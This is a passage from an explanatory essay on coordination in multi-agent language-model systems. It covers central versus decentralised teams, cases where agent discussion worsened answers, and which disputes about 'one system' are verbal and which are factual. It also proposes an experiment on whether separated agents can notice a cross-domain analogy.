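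Communication can also make a group's answer worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority opinion disappeared. In another, agents working in sequence reached a confident estimate because the later ones didn't check whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. These are single cases, so they don't show how common the problem is.

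*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats central and decentralised coordination as the two ends of a range. It finds that the best point on that range depends on the task, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' results.

None of these experiments shows whether general ability can come from parts that lack it, because the team members were language models, which can already combine some facts by themselves. Most of Kim and colleagues' teams also consisted of copies of one model, so they gained more from dividing the work than from having different skills. Their centralised teams that mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model.

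### Differences of fact and differences of words

Some of these disagreements are only about words. For example, a large group of agents might exchange messages in pairs using a common protocol. One person might call the protocol a unifying architecture, while another might say the group has none because it has no centre, even if they agree about everything the group can do. Similarly, people can describe a network without compartments as fully unified or as having nothing to unify.

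The term "one system" is just as flexible. Drexler's services look like separate systems if we consider them one by one, and more like a single system if we include the services that develop new ones. We can interpret GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 as those of one model that does much better with outside help, or of two different systems that contain the same model. The wording doesn't affect the scores, but it does affect whether we say that integration happens inside the system.

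Other disagreements are about facts. Sutton's view implies that more learning and computation will eventually connect what a system knows at least as well as any structure people design. Yudkowsky's implies that a system will fail if its designers leave out an essential part. Results on the two-step questions partly support both views, because better training helped ordinary transformers a great deal, but researchers first had to work out what was missing.

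An experiment could also test whether a group can notice an unexpected connection when none of its members knows both halves. Researchers could give one agent the fortress story and another the tumour problem, along with plenty of unrelated material, and let them communicate without telling them that anything is related. They could then compare the pair with a single agent given all the same material. If the pair did as well, noticing the connection wouldn't depend on one agent having all the material from the start. If the pair did much worse, adding a coordinator that saw summaries from both might close the gap, but the summaries might leave out the detail that mattered.

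Whether large groups need a centre is also a factual question. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents and got different results with two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and its centralised teams scaled better. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, centralised teams gained little from having more than five agents. Because the number of links between pairs grows so quickly with group size, a centre may become much more useful in far larger groups.
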